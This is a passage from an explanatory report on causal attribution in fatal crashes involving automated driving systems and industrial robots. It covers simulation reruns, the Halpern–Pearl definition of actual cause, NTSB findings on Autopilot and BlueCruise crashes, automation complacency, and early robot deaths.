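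The responder cases are a harder test, and the follow-up study with NIEON, a model of an attentive human driver, shows how much the result depends on which driver the software is compared with. Without the three rear-end collisions, there were 36 responder cases. The software avoided 20 of them without any emergency maneuver. In the other 16, it prevented 12 collisions, while NIEON, starting from the software's speed and position, prevented 10. The original drivers prevented none, since all the crashes were fatal. So the software looks far better than the original drivers and slightly better than an attentive human. It reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON, but the two differed by only two collisions out of 16.

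In one case NIEON hit the other vehicle slightly harder than the real driver did. The driver had been traveling just below the speed limit, while NIEON used the software's speed, which was exactly the limit.

An obvious objection is that Waymo was testing itself. It supplied the researchers, the software, the simulator and the reference driver, and it decided what counted as an emergency. The blind reconstructions help answer this objection, as do several choices that worked against the company. The team ran each case five times and reported the worst result. It also assumed that the other driver would not try to avoid the collision, although drivers often do. Having outsiders repeat the work would be a better answer than any of these precautions, but they would need access to Waymo's software and simulator.

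A second problem would remain even if outsiders got the same results. The researchers chose these crashes because a human had failed to avoid them, so the set contains no case in which a human driver prevented a death and the software would have failed. Software that prevented every one of these deaths but caused as many new ones would get the same score as software that prevented them all and caused none. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledged that the crashes might not represent those a widely deployed automated system would have. Only crash rates from real driving can reveal the deaths that the software causes.

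### When other people react

In a replay, the simulated car moves freely while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. This works for the first moments after a change and then becomes less and less realistic. Suppose the simulated car brakes two seconds earlier than the real one did. In a replay, the car behind repeats its recorded movements and runs into the back of it. In a closed-loop simulation, the other people react to the changed car, and it reacts to them.

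Waymo combined the two methods when it studied what would have happened if its test drivers had not taken over from the software. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that the company first simulated the car and checked whether it would have overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users. If necessary, it then simulated how those people would have reacted. This is a sensible way to remove false collisions, but it seems less likely to find new ones. For example, if a driver would have swerved to avoid the braking car and hit a cyclist, the study would miss that collision unless someone simulated the swerve.

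Closed-loop simulation needs a model of how other people behave, which is another source of error. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) described the company's model of human behavior as an active area of research. The problem had not been solved by 2026, when *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* compared simulated crashes with real ones. In the real crashes, vehicles braked harder and harder as the collision approached. Two existing methods, LD-scene and Strive, mostly had the other vehicle speeding up, while the study's own method, CrashSim, reproduced the braking.

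An investigator who used a simulation in which other drivers accelerate into danger would underestimate how often real drivers would have prevented the crash. Even a model that matches people in general can't show what one particular person would have done. Volvo's simulation of Herzberg's walk had the same limit.

### From one rerun to a probability

A reconstruction gives a single set of speeds, distances and reaction times, but investigators seldom know any of these exactly. They can run the model many times instead, drawing the uncertain values afresh each time from a stated distribution, which sets out how likely each value is. If θᵢ stands for the values in run i, and A(θᵢ) equals 1 when the person survives and 0 when they don't, the estimated probability of survival over N runs is

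P = (1/N) × [A(θ₁) + A(θ₂) + … + A(θ_N)]

In an invented case, a car going 30 mph hits and kills a man standing in the road, and investigators ask whether an attentive driver would have stopped in time. The man came into view 100 feet ahead. Braking at 0.8 g takes about 38 feet, which leaves the driver 62 feet, or 1.42 seconds, to react. If attentive drivers' reaction times are spread evenly between 0.8 and 2 seconds, about 52% of them would have stopped in time.

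The 52% depends on the spread of reaction times. If reaction times ranged only from 0.8 to 1.6 seconds, the figure would be 77%. It would be lower for a typical driver than for an attentive one. If one driver in ten is looking away and never brakes, the 52% falls to about 46%.

Uncertainty about a fact makes the probability itself uncertain. If the man came into view somewhere between 90 and 110 feet away, the probability could be anything from 33% to 70%. Better evidence could narrow that range because the distance had one true value that night, whereas drivers' reaction times vary no matter how thorough the investigation is. An investigator who averages over both and reports only "about 52%" hides that one more measurement might change the conclusion.

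### Rerunning learned software

Engineers train much of the software in an automated car on examples instead of writing out rules for each situation. Rerunning this software faithfully is harder than rerunning a braking formula.

A rerun meant to explain a death, like a road test on a matching car, needs the original software version and maps. In its study of test drivers' interventions, Waymo used the version that had been on the car. In Chandler, it tested the software it was about to use in February 2021 on crashes from years before, which was appropriate because the aim was to find out what its current software could do.

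A simulation can also get the timing wrong. A car's software consists of many modules that exchange messages. If a message about a pedestrian arrives a tenth of a second late, the planning module may act on old information, and a car going 45 mph travels almost seven feet in that time. A simulator on a fast office computer may not reproduce the delay. In the NIEON study, Waymo's engineers assumed that each module ran at the slow end of its normal range, which made the test harder for the software. For an actual death, investigators would want the delays recorded in that car's log.

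The software may also behave differently on identical runs. Scanlon and colleagues attributed this partly to the algorithms and partly to the order in which messages arrived in the simulator. Their five runs of each case varied only slightly, but in another crash a slight variation might determine whether the software brakes. If it brakes in 14 runs out of 20, investigators can't conclude that it would or would not have braked, only that the probability was around 70%. The crash itself may have been one of the cases in which it doesn't brake.

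The recorded sensor data no longer match the simulation once the simulated car departs from the real car's path. If the simulated car brakes earlier, its cameras would record the pedestrian from farther away, and no such images exist. A simulator has to create them, and machine-learning software may respond to artificial images differently from real ones.

The best safeguard is to simulate the crash first with nothing changed. If the software doesn't repeat the detections and decisions recorded in its log, investigators have little reason to trust what it does once they change something. A simulation that passes this test may still be wrong after the change.

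### When the but-for test fails

The but-for test sometimes gives a strange result even when investigators know what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose a driverless shuttle kills a man in its path, and investigators find that its software never detected him and its brakes had seized. If the software alone had worked, the brakes would not have responded, and if the brakes alone had worked, the software would not have commanded them to stop the shuttle. He would have died either way, so neither failure passes the but-for test.

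Philosophers call a death overdetermined when either of two failures would have been enough to cause it. Two failed safeguards don't always produce this situation. If the shuttle had carried two independent braking systems, either of which could have stopped it, then repairing either one would have saved the man, and both failures would pass the test. The test breaks down when every safeguard has to work to prevent the death, because repairing only one would not have saved him.

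The test fails only when investigators apply it to individual parts. A shuttle in full working order would have stopped, so the condition of the shuttle as a whole passes the test. An investigator who only has to decide whether the machine caused the death needs to go no further. But the software company and the brake manufacturer can each argue, correctly, that fixing their product alone would not have prevented the death.

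Pre-emption occurs when one cause produces an outcome before another can. Suppose a speeding truck kills a cyclist one second before a driverless car with faulty software would have hit and killed her. Without the truck she would still have died, so the truck fails the but-for test, although it plainly killed her. Describing the outcome more precisely, as her death at that second, makes the truck a cause, but it also makes a cause of anything else that changed the timing, including a red light that stopped her a minute earlier.

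### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of "actual cause" in 2001 that deals with such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). The 2015 version applies the but-for test while holding some other facts as they actually were.

The definition starts from a causal model M, which is a list of variables and an equation for each one that shows how it depends on the others. A context u sets the background conditions. In symbols, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

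- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ. Both the cause and the outcome really happened.
- **AC2:** there is a set of other variables W, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If we change X to x′ and hold W at its actual values, the outcome does not happen.
- **AC3:** X is minimal. No smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The symbol ⊨ means "makes true", ← means "set to", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If W is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause.

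To apply this to the cyclist, let T = 1 if the truck hits her, C = 1 if the car's software is faulty, and H = 1 if the car hits her. The car hits her only if its software is faulty and the truck has not hit her first, so H = 1 exactly when C = 1 and T = 0. She dies, D = 1, if either vehicle hits her. The actual values are T = 1, C = 1, H = 0 and D = 1. If we set T to 0 and hold H at its actual value of 0, neither vehicle hits her and she lives, so the truck is a cause. If we set C to 0, she still dies, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so the faulty software is not a cause.

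For the shuttle, let S = 1 if the software misses the man, B = 1 if the brakes have seized, and D = 1 if he dies. Either failure is enough to kill him, so D = max(S, B). Changing S or B alone leaves D at 1 because the other is still 1, but changing both saves him. The actual cause is therefore S = 1 and B = 1 together, and Halpern calls each failure "part of a cause". This seems a reasonable description of the accident, and it prevents the two companies from avoiding responsibility by blaming each other.

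The 2001 and 2005 versions reach a similar result differently. They allow us, within limits, to set other variables to values they did not actually have. If we suppose that the brakes were working, whether the person dies depends on whether the software fails. The same reasoning applies to the brakes, so each failure is a cause in its own right.

### Objections to the definition

The result depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose the brake manufacturer's expert adds a variable F, which equals 1 if the shuttle commands the brakes and they fail to respond. F is 1 only if B = 1 and S = 0, and the man dies if S = 1 or F = 1. The facts haven't changed, but the equations now have the same form as those for the truck and the car. If we set S to 0 and hold F at its actual value of 0, the man lives. The software's failure is now a cause by itself, and the seized brakes no longer count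 as a cause.

| Test | Model with S, B and D | Model that adds F |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | Neither failure | Neither failure |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Each failure | Software only |
| Halpern, 2015 | Both together, each being part of the cause | Software only |

Halpern regards this sensitivity as a feature, because adding a variable for the mechanism shows that we care how the outcome came about. That is fair in philosophy, but it is a problem in an investigation, where each company would choose the model that clears it. The brake manufacturer could say that its brakes never had the chance to fail. The software company could reply that holding F at 0 means imagining that the shuttle commands its seized brakes and they work anyway. This reply has some force, but the truck example also requires imagining that a faulty car somehow misses the cyclist, and few people object to the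 result there.

Another objection is that equations leave out what people regard as normal. Halpern gives the example of a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee when an assassin has already decided not to poison it. Under the earlier versions, the antidote is a cause of the person's survival, though most people would disagree. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, called this kind of problem a "serious defect" and repaired it by ranking situations by how normal they are. The 2015 version gets the coffee example mostly right without the ranking, but still needs it in other cases.

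But someone has to decide what is normal. For the Tempe crash, the ranking would depend on the same disputed expectations about operators and software that the NTSB's ordering of causes seems to be based on.

The definition also assumes the equations are known. In a real crash, investigators are trying to discover them using the simulations described above, which often produce a probability. A model can represent chance through its background conditions, but the investigator may then have to conclude that the software was a cause under some conditions and not others. No one has proved the definition correct, and Halpern doubts that such a proof is possible. He argues only that the definition is useful, and notes that the literature is full of definitions and counterexamples to them.

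Finally, actual causation is all or nothing. In Halpern's example, two companies dump pollutant in a river and the fish die. Company A dumps 100 kilograms and company B dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are causes. If it takes 50, each dumped enough alone, and the 2015 version counts them as a joint cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause, because A's waste was enough to kill the fish by itself and B's was not. Halpern observes that the law would typically still count B as a contributor, and suggests handling this with separate measures of responsibility and blame.

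## If a human was supposed to be watching, how is the cause divided?

Under Halpern's definition, two failures can be joint causes of a death, but the definition does not rank them. The NTSB ranks causes by deciding which to call probable causes, which to call contributing factors and which to list first. It has published findings on six crashes in which a Level 2 system was on and the driver, who was supposed to be watching the road, did not react to a hazard. Four involved Teslas using Autopilot and two Fords using BlueCruise.

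| Crash | Probable cause, in the NTSB's order | Contributing factors |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, 2016 (one death) | Truck driver failed to yield; Tesla driver was inattentive because of overreliance on automation | Autopilot's design, which permitted long disengagement |
| Culver City, California, 2018 (no injuries) | Tesla driver failed to respond because of inattention and overreliance; Autopilot's design; driver used it against Tesla's guidance | None |
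| Mountain View, California, 2018 (one death) | Autopilot steered out of the lane; driver failed to respond because of distraction, probably a phone game, and overreliance | Ineffective driver monitoring; for the severity of the injuries, a damaged crash barrier |
| Delray Beach, Florida, 2019 (one death) | Truck driver failed to yield; Tesla driver was inattentive because of overreliance | Autopilot's design; Tesla's failure to limit where it worked; NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking such limits |
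| San Antonio, Texas, 2024 (one death) | Ford driver failed to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation screen, and overreliance | The system's inability to detect the stopped car; the stopped car's position, possibly due to its driver's drinking |
| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, 2024 (two deaths) | Ford driver failed to respond because of alcohol, probable phone use, overreliance and misuse | Driver's speed; Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise |

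The NTSB lists a person first among the causes in every case except Mountain View, where Autopilot steered the car toward a barrier. In the other five crashes, the automation failed to deal with a vehicle in its way. The NTSB named the automation or its maker in all six cases, but included them in the probable cause only in Culver City and Mountain View.

### Williston and Delray Beach

On May 7, 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, and a Tesla Model S going 74 mph hit the side of its trailer. The car lost its roof as it passed underneath, and its driver, Joshua Brown, died. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and had detected Brown's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.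 He last touched the controls almost two minutes before the crash, to raise the cruising speed.

Autopilot did not detect the truck because Tesla had not designed it to recognize traffic crossing the car's path. In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use the system only on highways with entrance and exit ramps, where such traffic is rare. This road had ordinary junctions, but drivers could still use Autopilot on it. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers prevent such systems from running on unsuitable roads.

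Almost three years later, a Tesla Model 3 went under a trailer at 69 mph in Delray Beach. The truck driver had slowed for a stop sign but did not stop, and the Tesla's driver neither braked nor steered. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* lists the causes in the same order as the Williston report, but its contributing factors are harsher on Tesla. At Williston, the NTSB found that Autopilot's design had contributed to the driver's overreliance on it. At Delray Beach, it found that the design had contributed to the crash itself, as had Tesla's failure to limit where the system worked and NHTSA's failure to check for such limits.

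The two crashes happened in nearly the same way, so the tougher wording probably reflects what the company and the regulator had failed to do in between. In 2017, the NTSB had recommended limits on where these systems could run. By September 2019, Tesla had not replied to a companion recommendation on monitoring drivers, according to *Tesla's Autopilot System Was Partly to Blame for 2018 Crash* (Levin and Beene, 2019). Ignoring a warning makes a company more blameworthy, but it doesn't change what would have happened with a different design.

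That counterfactual is fairly strong for both crashes. If Autopilot had been unavailable on these roads, the drivers would have had to steer and couldn't have looked away for minutes at a time. They might still have missed the trucks, as drivers of ordinary cars sometimes do.

### Culver City

On January 22, 2018, a Tesla Model S hit a fire engine that was blocking a carpool lane in Culver City, California. Nobody was hurt, but the car's data show that checking a driver's hands can reveal little. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019), Autopilot detected the driver's hands for only 51 seconds of the last 13 minutes and 48 seconds before the crash. It showed him four visual alerts and sounded one chime.

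The 51-second figure may be too low, because Autopilot sensed turning force on the wheel and could miss a light touch. The driver said he had been resting his hand on his knee while touching the wheel. He also said he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and a witness thought he was looking down at a phone.

In the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds before the crash, Autopilot detected no hands on the wheel and gave no alert. The car had slowed below 25 mph in heavy traffic, and at that speed the software waited ten minutes before alerting the driver. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes to avoid the fire engine. With the lane apparently clear, the Tesla sped up from 21 to 31 mph, toward the 80 mph the driver had set. The car warned him 0.49 seconds before impact and did not brake.

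By the time the NTSB published its report, a newer version of Autopilot alerted drivers after two minutes at such speeds. It would have alerted this driver about 100 seconds before the crash. But that might have made no difference, because he could have ended the alert by nudging the wheel, and the next one would not have been due until after the impact. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had already called steering force a poor way to judge attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

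The NTSB made Autopilot's design part of the probable cause at Culver City, though it had called much the same weakness a contributing factor at Williston. The evidence doesn't seem to differ in a way that explains this, so the choice of category isn't a reliable measure of how much the design contributed to a crash.

### Mountain View: why Huang crashed and why he died

On March 23, 2018, Walter Huang was driving his Model X to work on a highway in Mountain View, where a left-hand exit splits off. A gore area, a paved triangle marked off with painted lines, lies between the two roads and leads to the end of a concrete barrier. GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* reported that Autopilot lost track of the lane lines and followed other lines into the gore. About 3.5 seconds before the crash, it was tracking the two edges of the gore as if they marked a lane. The car hit the barrier at about 71 mph.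 It gave no collision warning, and neither Huang nor the car braked.

Autopilot had made similar mistakes there before. Insurance Journal's *Safety Probe Finds Tesla Driver Killed in Crash Reported Prior Autopilot Problems* (2020) described data from earlier trips showing that the car had steered toward the same area and Huang had corrected it. His family told investigators that this had happened many times, according to GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?*

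The earlier errors support the NTSB's decision to list Autopilot first among the causes, because they suggest a repeatable fault in how the software handled that stretch of road. They also strengthen the case against Huang, who knew of the fault and could have taken over before he reached the gore. The NTSB found that he had probably been playing a game on his phone. The car did not detect his hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash.

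The steering error and the game only partly explain Huang's death. The barrier had a crash attenuator, a device that crumples to absorb the force of a collision, but an earlier crash had wrecked it. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* attributes the delay in replacing it to the highway patrol's failure to report the damage and the state transportation department's slow repairs. According to The Almanac, the NTSB found that he would probably have survived if the attenuator had been working.

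The missing attenuator was therefore a but-for cause of Huang's death but not of the crash, since the car would have left its lane whatever stood at the end of the gore. The NTSB accordingly listed the attenuator only as a factor in the severity of his injuries. The car's battery caught fire, but witnesses pulled Huang out before the flames engulfed the car, and he died of blunt-force injuries.

### San Antonio

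The Honda that the Ford hit in San Antonio had stopped in the center lane of a lit, straight highway. The Ford's driver had a clear view of it for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at 74.7 mph. The NTSB concluded that at least some of the Honda's lights were probably on. A woman driving the same way shortly before had seen the Honda and changed lanes, which is evidence that a driver could avoid it, though by her own account she did so only narrowly.

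The Ford driver told police that he was following directions to a charging station. The car's records fit this account. They show that he looked at the center screen for most of the last five seconds, despite the warnings 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Neither he nor the car braked or steered away.

He was also the only dependable safeguard against a stopped car at that speed. Ford had designed the car's adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was going faster than 65 mph, because at long range the system might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake needlessly. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) could in principle respond at any speed, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such a system to recognize a stationary car at night at highway speed.

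The NTSB listed the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. It did not list the driver-monitoring system, although it concluded that the system did not effectively prevent distraction, because a 0.2-second glance at the road could restart its timer.

A stricter monitor might not have saved the Honda's driver. Euro NCAP gives its top ratings only to cars that warn drivers who have looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. If the Ford driver never looked ahead for that long, such a monitor would have warned him about eight seconds before the crash, when the Ford warned him anyway. If he looked ahead for two seconds between his two warnings, the count might have reached 10 seconds only in the last few seconds, or never.

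The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which seems slightly wrong. One look away, lasting five or eight seconds, ended with the warning 29 seconds before the crash, so most of it fell outside the 30-second period. The total covers the last 34 to 37 seconds.

### Philadelphia: 72 mph instead of 45

The Philadelphia driver was going 72.4 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimated from a hospital blood test that her blood alcohol level was between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per deciliter when she crashed. Pennsylvania law presumes a driver is impaired at 0.08. Another test found THC, the active ingredient in cannabis. She was probably looking at a phone at the top of the steering wheel, which Ford's driver-monitoring system could not distinguish from watching the road. The system also could not detect impairment.

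The NTSB calculated that, without traffic in the way, the stopped Hyundai would have been visible from at least 524 feet. That would have given her about 5 seconds at her speed and 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph limit. But a car ahead of her had swerved around the Hyundai and may have hidden it until late.

Suppose the driver first had a clear view of the Hyundai at 209 feet, her distance from it two seconds before impact. An attentive driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and braked at 0.8 g would need about 375 feet to stop from 72 mph, so she would have hit the Hyundai at roughly 63 mph. From 45 mph she would need only about 184 feet and would have stopped about 25 feet short of it. Even with a sober driver watching the road, the car's speed could therefore have determined whether it hit the Hyundai.

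The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the car's collision warning and AEB would also have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. It based this on tests in which the Mach-E had done well against stopped cars at up to 49.7 mph. The rule that made the cruise control ignore stationary vehicles would not have applied at 45 mph. From September 2029, a federal standard will require AEB on most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, in daylight and darkness.

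The finding is deliberately cautious, because test results can't establish that this car would have recognized this Hyundai. A milder crash might also have killed the two men, since one was standing in the road and the other was getting out of his car.

Ford's share of the cause concerns a feature that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit. BlueCruise could run without it, and drivers could set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB inferred that the feature was off, because it would have held the car to 65 mph in a 45 mph zone. That follows only if the car's camera had read the 45 mph signs. If the car was using the 55 mph limit from its map, the feature would have allowed 75 mph and could have been on. In either case, the feature would have reduced the danger much more if Ford had required drivers to use it and allowed a smaller margin over the limit.

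The NTSB listed the car's failure to detect the stopped vehicle as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash but not in the Philadelphia crash, although it concluded that both were probably beyond the system's capabilities. One possible reason is that the Philadelphia driver's speed helped put that crash beyond what the system could handle, while the San Antonio driver was only about 5 mph over the limit.

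### Automation complacency

The NTSB found overreliance on automation in all six crashes, and it uses the term almost interchangeably with complacency. It draws on decades of research, including a 1993 study by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Forty volunteers used a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges for faults, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine was equally reliable throughout for some volunteers, while its reliability rose and fell for others.

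After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. The first group caught about a third of failures, and the second about 80%. Volunteers did well with both kinds of routine when watching the gauges was their only task.

Volunteers in the experiment therefore became complacent only when they had other tasks to do. The researchers assigned those tasks, whereas a driver using Autopilot chooses to pick up a phone, which supports the manufacturers' view that the driver is at fault. But a car that steers itself also frees the driver's hands and makes a phone much easier to use.

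Studies on real roads suggest that drivers pay less attention when a system is helping them drive. In research the NTSB reviewed, drivers using Level 2 systems handled phones and other devices more, and looked away from the road for longer, than when they drove by hand. In another study, drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel got an initial warning for taking them off every 3.2 miles on average. An Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) survey found that between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving. That spread suggests that a system's design and marketing affect how much people trust it, though manufacturers may also attract different kinds of drivers.

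Drivers can miss hazards without any automation. In a laboratory study, people watching short clips of driving missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one. Hardly anyone expects a stopped car in the middle of a highway at night, so investigators can't assume that every driver who hits one had come to rely on the automation.

### How investigators infer complacency

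Investigators have to infer that a driver trusted a machine too much, because no recorder can show it. They base the inference on how the driver used the system earlier in the trip and on the driver's failure to respond to a visible hazard, after looking for other explanations such as fatigue or illness.

In its probable cause for the Williston crash, the NTSB said that Brown's inattention was "due to overreliance". It relied on his long periods without his hands on the wheel and his use of Autopilot on a road it was not meant for, and it found no evidence of fatigue, alcohol or drugs. Yet it also concluded that it could not determine the reason for his inattention. The two statements are compatible if the NTSB meant that it knew why Brown felt able to stop watching, but not what he was doing instead. That is a reasonable reading, though the only evidence for why he felt able to stop watching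 is his pattern of use.

The inference that the San Antonio driver relied too much on BlueCruise has a different weakness. The NTSB cited his brief glances at the road, the earlier warnings and evidence that he understood BlueCruise, but people also stare at navigation screens in ordinary cars. The best evidence of overreliance would be that he looked away more with BlueCruise on than when driving by hand. Ford's monitoring module can't provide that comparison because it records only while BlueCruise is on. The road studies make overreliance likely, but they describe drivers in general.

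The evidence for overreliance is weakest in the Philadelphia crash, because the driver had been drinking, and alcohol alone can make a driver miss a stopped car. The NTSB inferred that she was also relying too much on the automation, partly because she had probably held her phone where it would not trigger a warning. She may have held it there to avoid the warning, but drivers of ordinary cars also hold phones there to keep the road in view. The NTSB attributed her disengagement "at least partially" to overreliance.

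The evidence is best for the Mountain View crash, where Huang's phone and the car's record of earlier trips let investigators establish more than that he missed a hazard. This evidence suggests deliberate misuse, which the NTSB distinguishes from the mind-wandering that comes from having too little to do. A better alert might refocus a driver whose mind has wandered, but a driver playing a game may look for a way around it.

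### Why the driver and the design can both be causes

A driver's distraction and a design that permitted it can both be causes of the same crash. If the design made it easy to look away and the driver did so before the car hit something, changing either the design or the driver's behavior could have prevented the crash, so both can pass the but-for test.

"Permitted" is a weaker word than "caused", however. A car with no driver monitoring permits distraction on every trip, even when the driver pays attention. The design is a cause of a particular crash only if a better design could have changed what that driver did, early enough to affect the outcome.

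The six crashes differ on this point. Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would have prevented the Williston and Delray Beach drivers from using it. Earlier alerts might have made no difference in Culver City, and the San Antonio driver looked away again within seconds of a warning. In Philadelphia, the most effective change would have been a car that detected the driver's drinking and would not move. The NTSB criticized NHTSA for missing Congress's deadline to issue a rule on such technology. That deadline was November 2024, eight months after the crash, so missing it cannot have contributed to the deaths.

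### Do human supervisors take the blame for machines?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators often take the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the system's reputation and the company behind it. Her main examples are the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

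The NTSB's findings only partly fit this description. It blamed the automation or its maker to some degree in every case, and at Mountain View it listed Autopilot first. The drivers also had more control than the operators Elish describes. Each could have braked at any time, and most had several seconds to do so. The Philadelphia driver chose to drink and to speed, and Huang chose to play a game on a stretch of road where he knew the car made mistakes.

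Elish's argument is stronger if control includes control over one's own attention. As the NTSB acknowledged after the Tempe crash, people are poor at monitoring automation, and a Level 2 system gives the driver that job. Naming the driver first therefore emphasizes the part of the system least likely to improve. Tesla could change the software in every car at once, as it did four months after the Williston crash, but nobody can change all drivers' behavior that way. The consequences outside the NTSB can also be uneven. The operator in Tempe pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber.

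The NTSB's recommendations matter more than the order in which it lists the causes. After the two Ford crashes, it addressed its new recommendations to Ford, NHTSA and the Department of Transportation, and none to drivers. It asked NHTSA to require driver monitors that add up short glances away from the road and can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone. These requests suggest that the NTSB did not think the drivers were the whole explanation.

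Manufacturers reply that they warn drivers, who remain responsible. Tesla told Levin and Beene that Autopilot "repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility to remain attentive" and stops working for those who ignore its warnings. Ford tells owners in its manual that they are responsible for keeping their eyes on the road at all times. Tesla also said that drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance. Even if that is true on average, it doesn't show what Autopilot did in a particular crash.

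In Williston, Autopilot showed Brown seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and sounded a chime six times. The Culver City driver knew that the car could not fully drive itself, though he had not read the manual. These facts support holding the drivers responsible, but they also suggest that such warnings don't reliably make people watch the road. After Williston, Tesla shortened the time before an alert and locked drivers out of Autosteer after three alerts in one trip. The crashes in Culver City, Mountain View and Delray Beach all happened after that change.

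The warnings also left out information that drivers needed. Ford's manual said that the cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but not that it did not respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph. The NTSB wrote in 2026 that unfamiliarity with the systems had not been a factor in any of its Level 2 investigations. That is hard to reconcile with its 2017 finding that the way Brown used Autopilot indicated he did not understand the system's limitations. The NTSB also had no information on how well the Philadelphia driver knew BlueCruise.

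In a 2018 test-track experiment, Trent Victor and colleagues told drivers about the limits of a highly reliable automated car and reminded them to supervise it. After about half an hour, the car approached an object it would not avoid, either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. A driver-monitoring camera would have recorded all 21 as attentive. Most drivers avoided the object, so the task was possible, but a manufacturer that relies on instructions and reminders should expect some drivers to fail.

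## How are deaths caused by industrial robots investigated?

Industrial robots usually work behind a fence, and nobody has to supervise them the way a driver supervises a Level 2 car. When one kills someone, investigators focus less on whether anyone was paying attention than on why a person was inside the fence and what set the robot moving. In the United States, most of this work falls to OSHA, which enforces workplace safety rules, and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which does research and cannot punish anyone. Unlike the NTSB, neither agency issues a formal finding of probable cause.

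### How many people robots kill

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths, or about three every two years. The number comes from a census of fatal work injuries that the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government records. The census had no separate code for robots, so Layne, a NIOSH researcher, searched its short written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read the matches to confirm that a robot had played a part.

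In 32 of the 41 cases, the description showed that a robot moving under its own power had made contact with the person. In at least 24, someone was doing maintenance on the robot. The descriptions gave the type of maintenance in 17 of those cases, and in 12 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Many of the victims had therefore gone to a robot because something had stopped working.

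"Robot-related" is broader than "caused by a robot". Under Layne's rules, a worker who fell from a height while servicing a robot would count, even if the robot never moved. But the search would miss any death whose description used none of the keywords, and Layne thought the total was probably too low. According to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*, NIOSH researchers had earlier reported 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a period two years longer. The two counts were probably based on different definitions of a robot.

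The descriptions are also weak evidence about causes. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases from 1992 to 2004 and 73% of those from 2005 to 2017, but some of the increase may reflect fuller descriptions, because census staff had much more room to describe each death from 2011.

Studies of injuries have the same difficulty. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020* (2026) also relied on a keyword search. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, a study of the severe injuries that employers report to OSHA, called for more structured and detailed descriptions. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covered 369 accidents that injured robot operators between 2009 and 2019. The study traced each direct cause to a root cause using basic facts such as the type of accident, the injured body part and the work procedure. Such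 facts can show that a robot's arm crushed someone's hand but seldom show why the arm moved.

### Two early deaths

Robert Williams, the first person known to have been killed by an industrial robot in the United States, worked at a Ford plant in Michigan where robots fetched parts from storage shelves. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts that the automated inventory system had a problem on January 25, 1979, so Williams went into the shelves himself, and a robot's arm hit him. According to Layne, the robot kept working and nobody found Williams for 30 minutes. The robot probably had no way to detect a person, so its movement needs little explanation. It was doing its ordinary job in a space that Williams had entered because the inventory system was not working properly.

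Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan, died in July 1981. According to press accounts, he crossed the fence around a faulty robot without opening the gate, which would have cut the robot's power. The robot started while he was working on it, and its arm pushed him into a grinding machine. Most accounts say he switched the robot on by accident, but few explain how anyone knew this.

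### The rules inspectors apply

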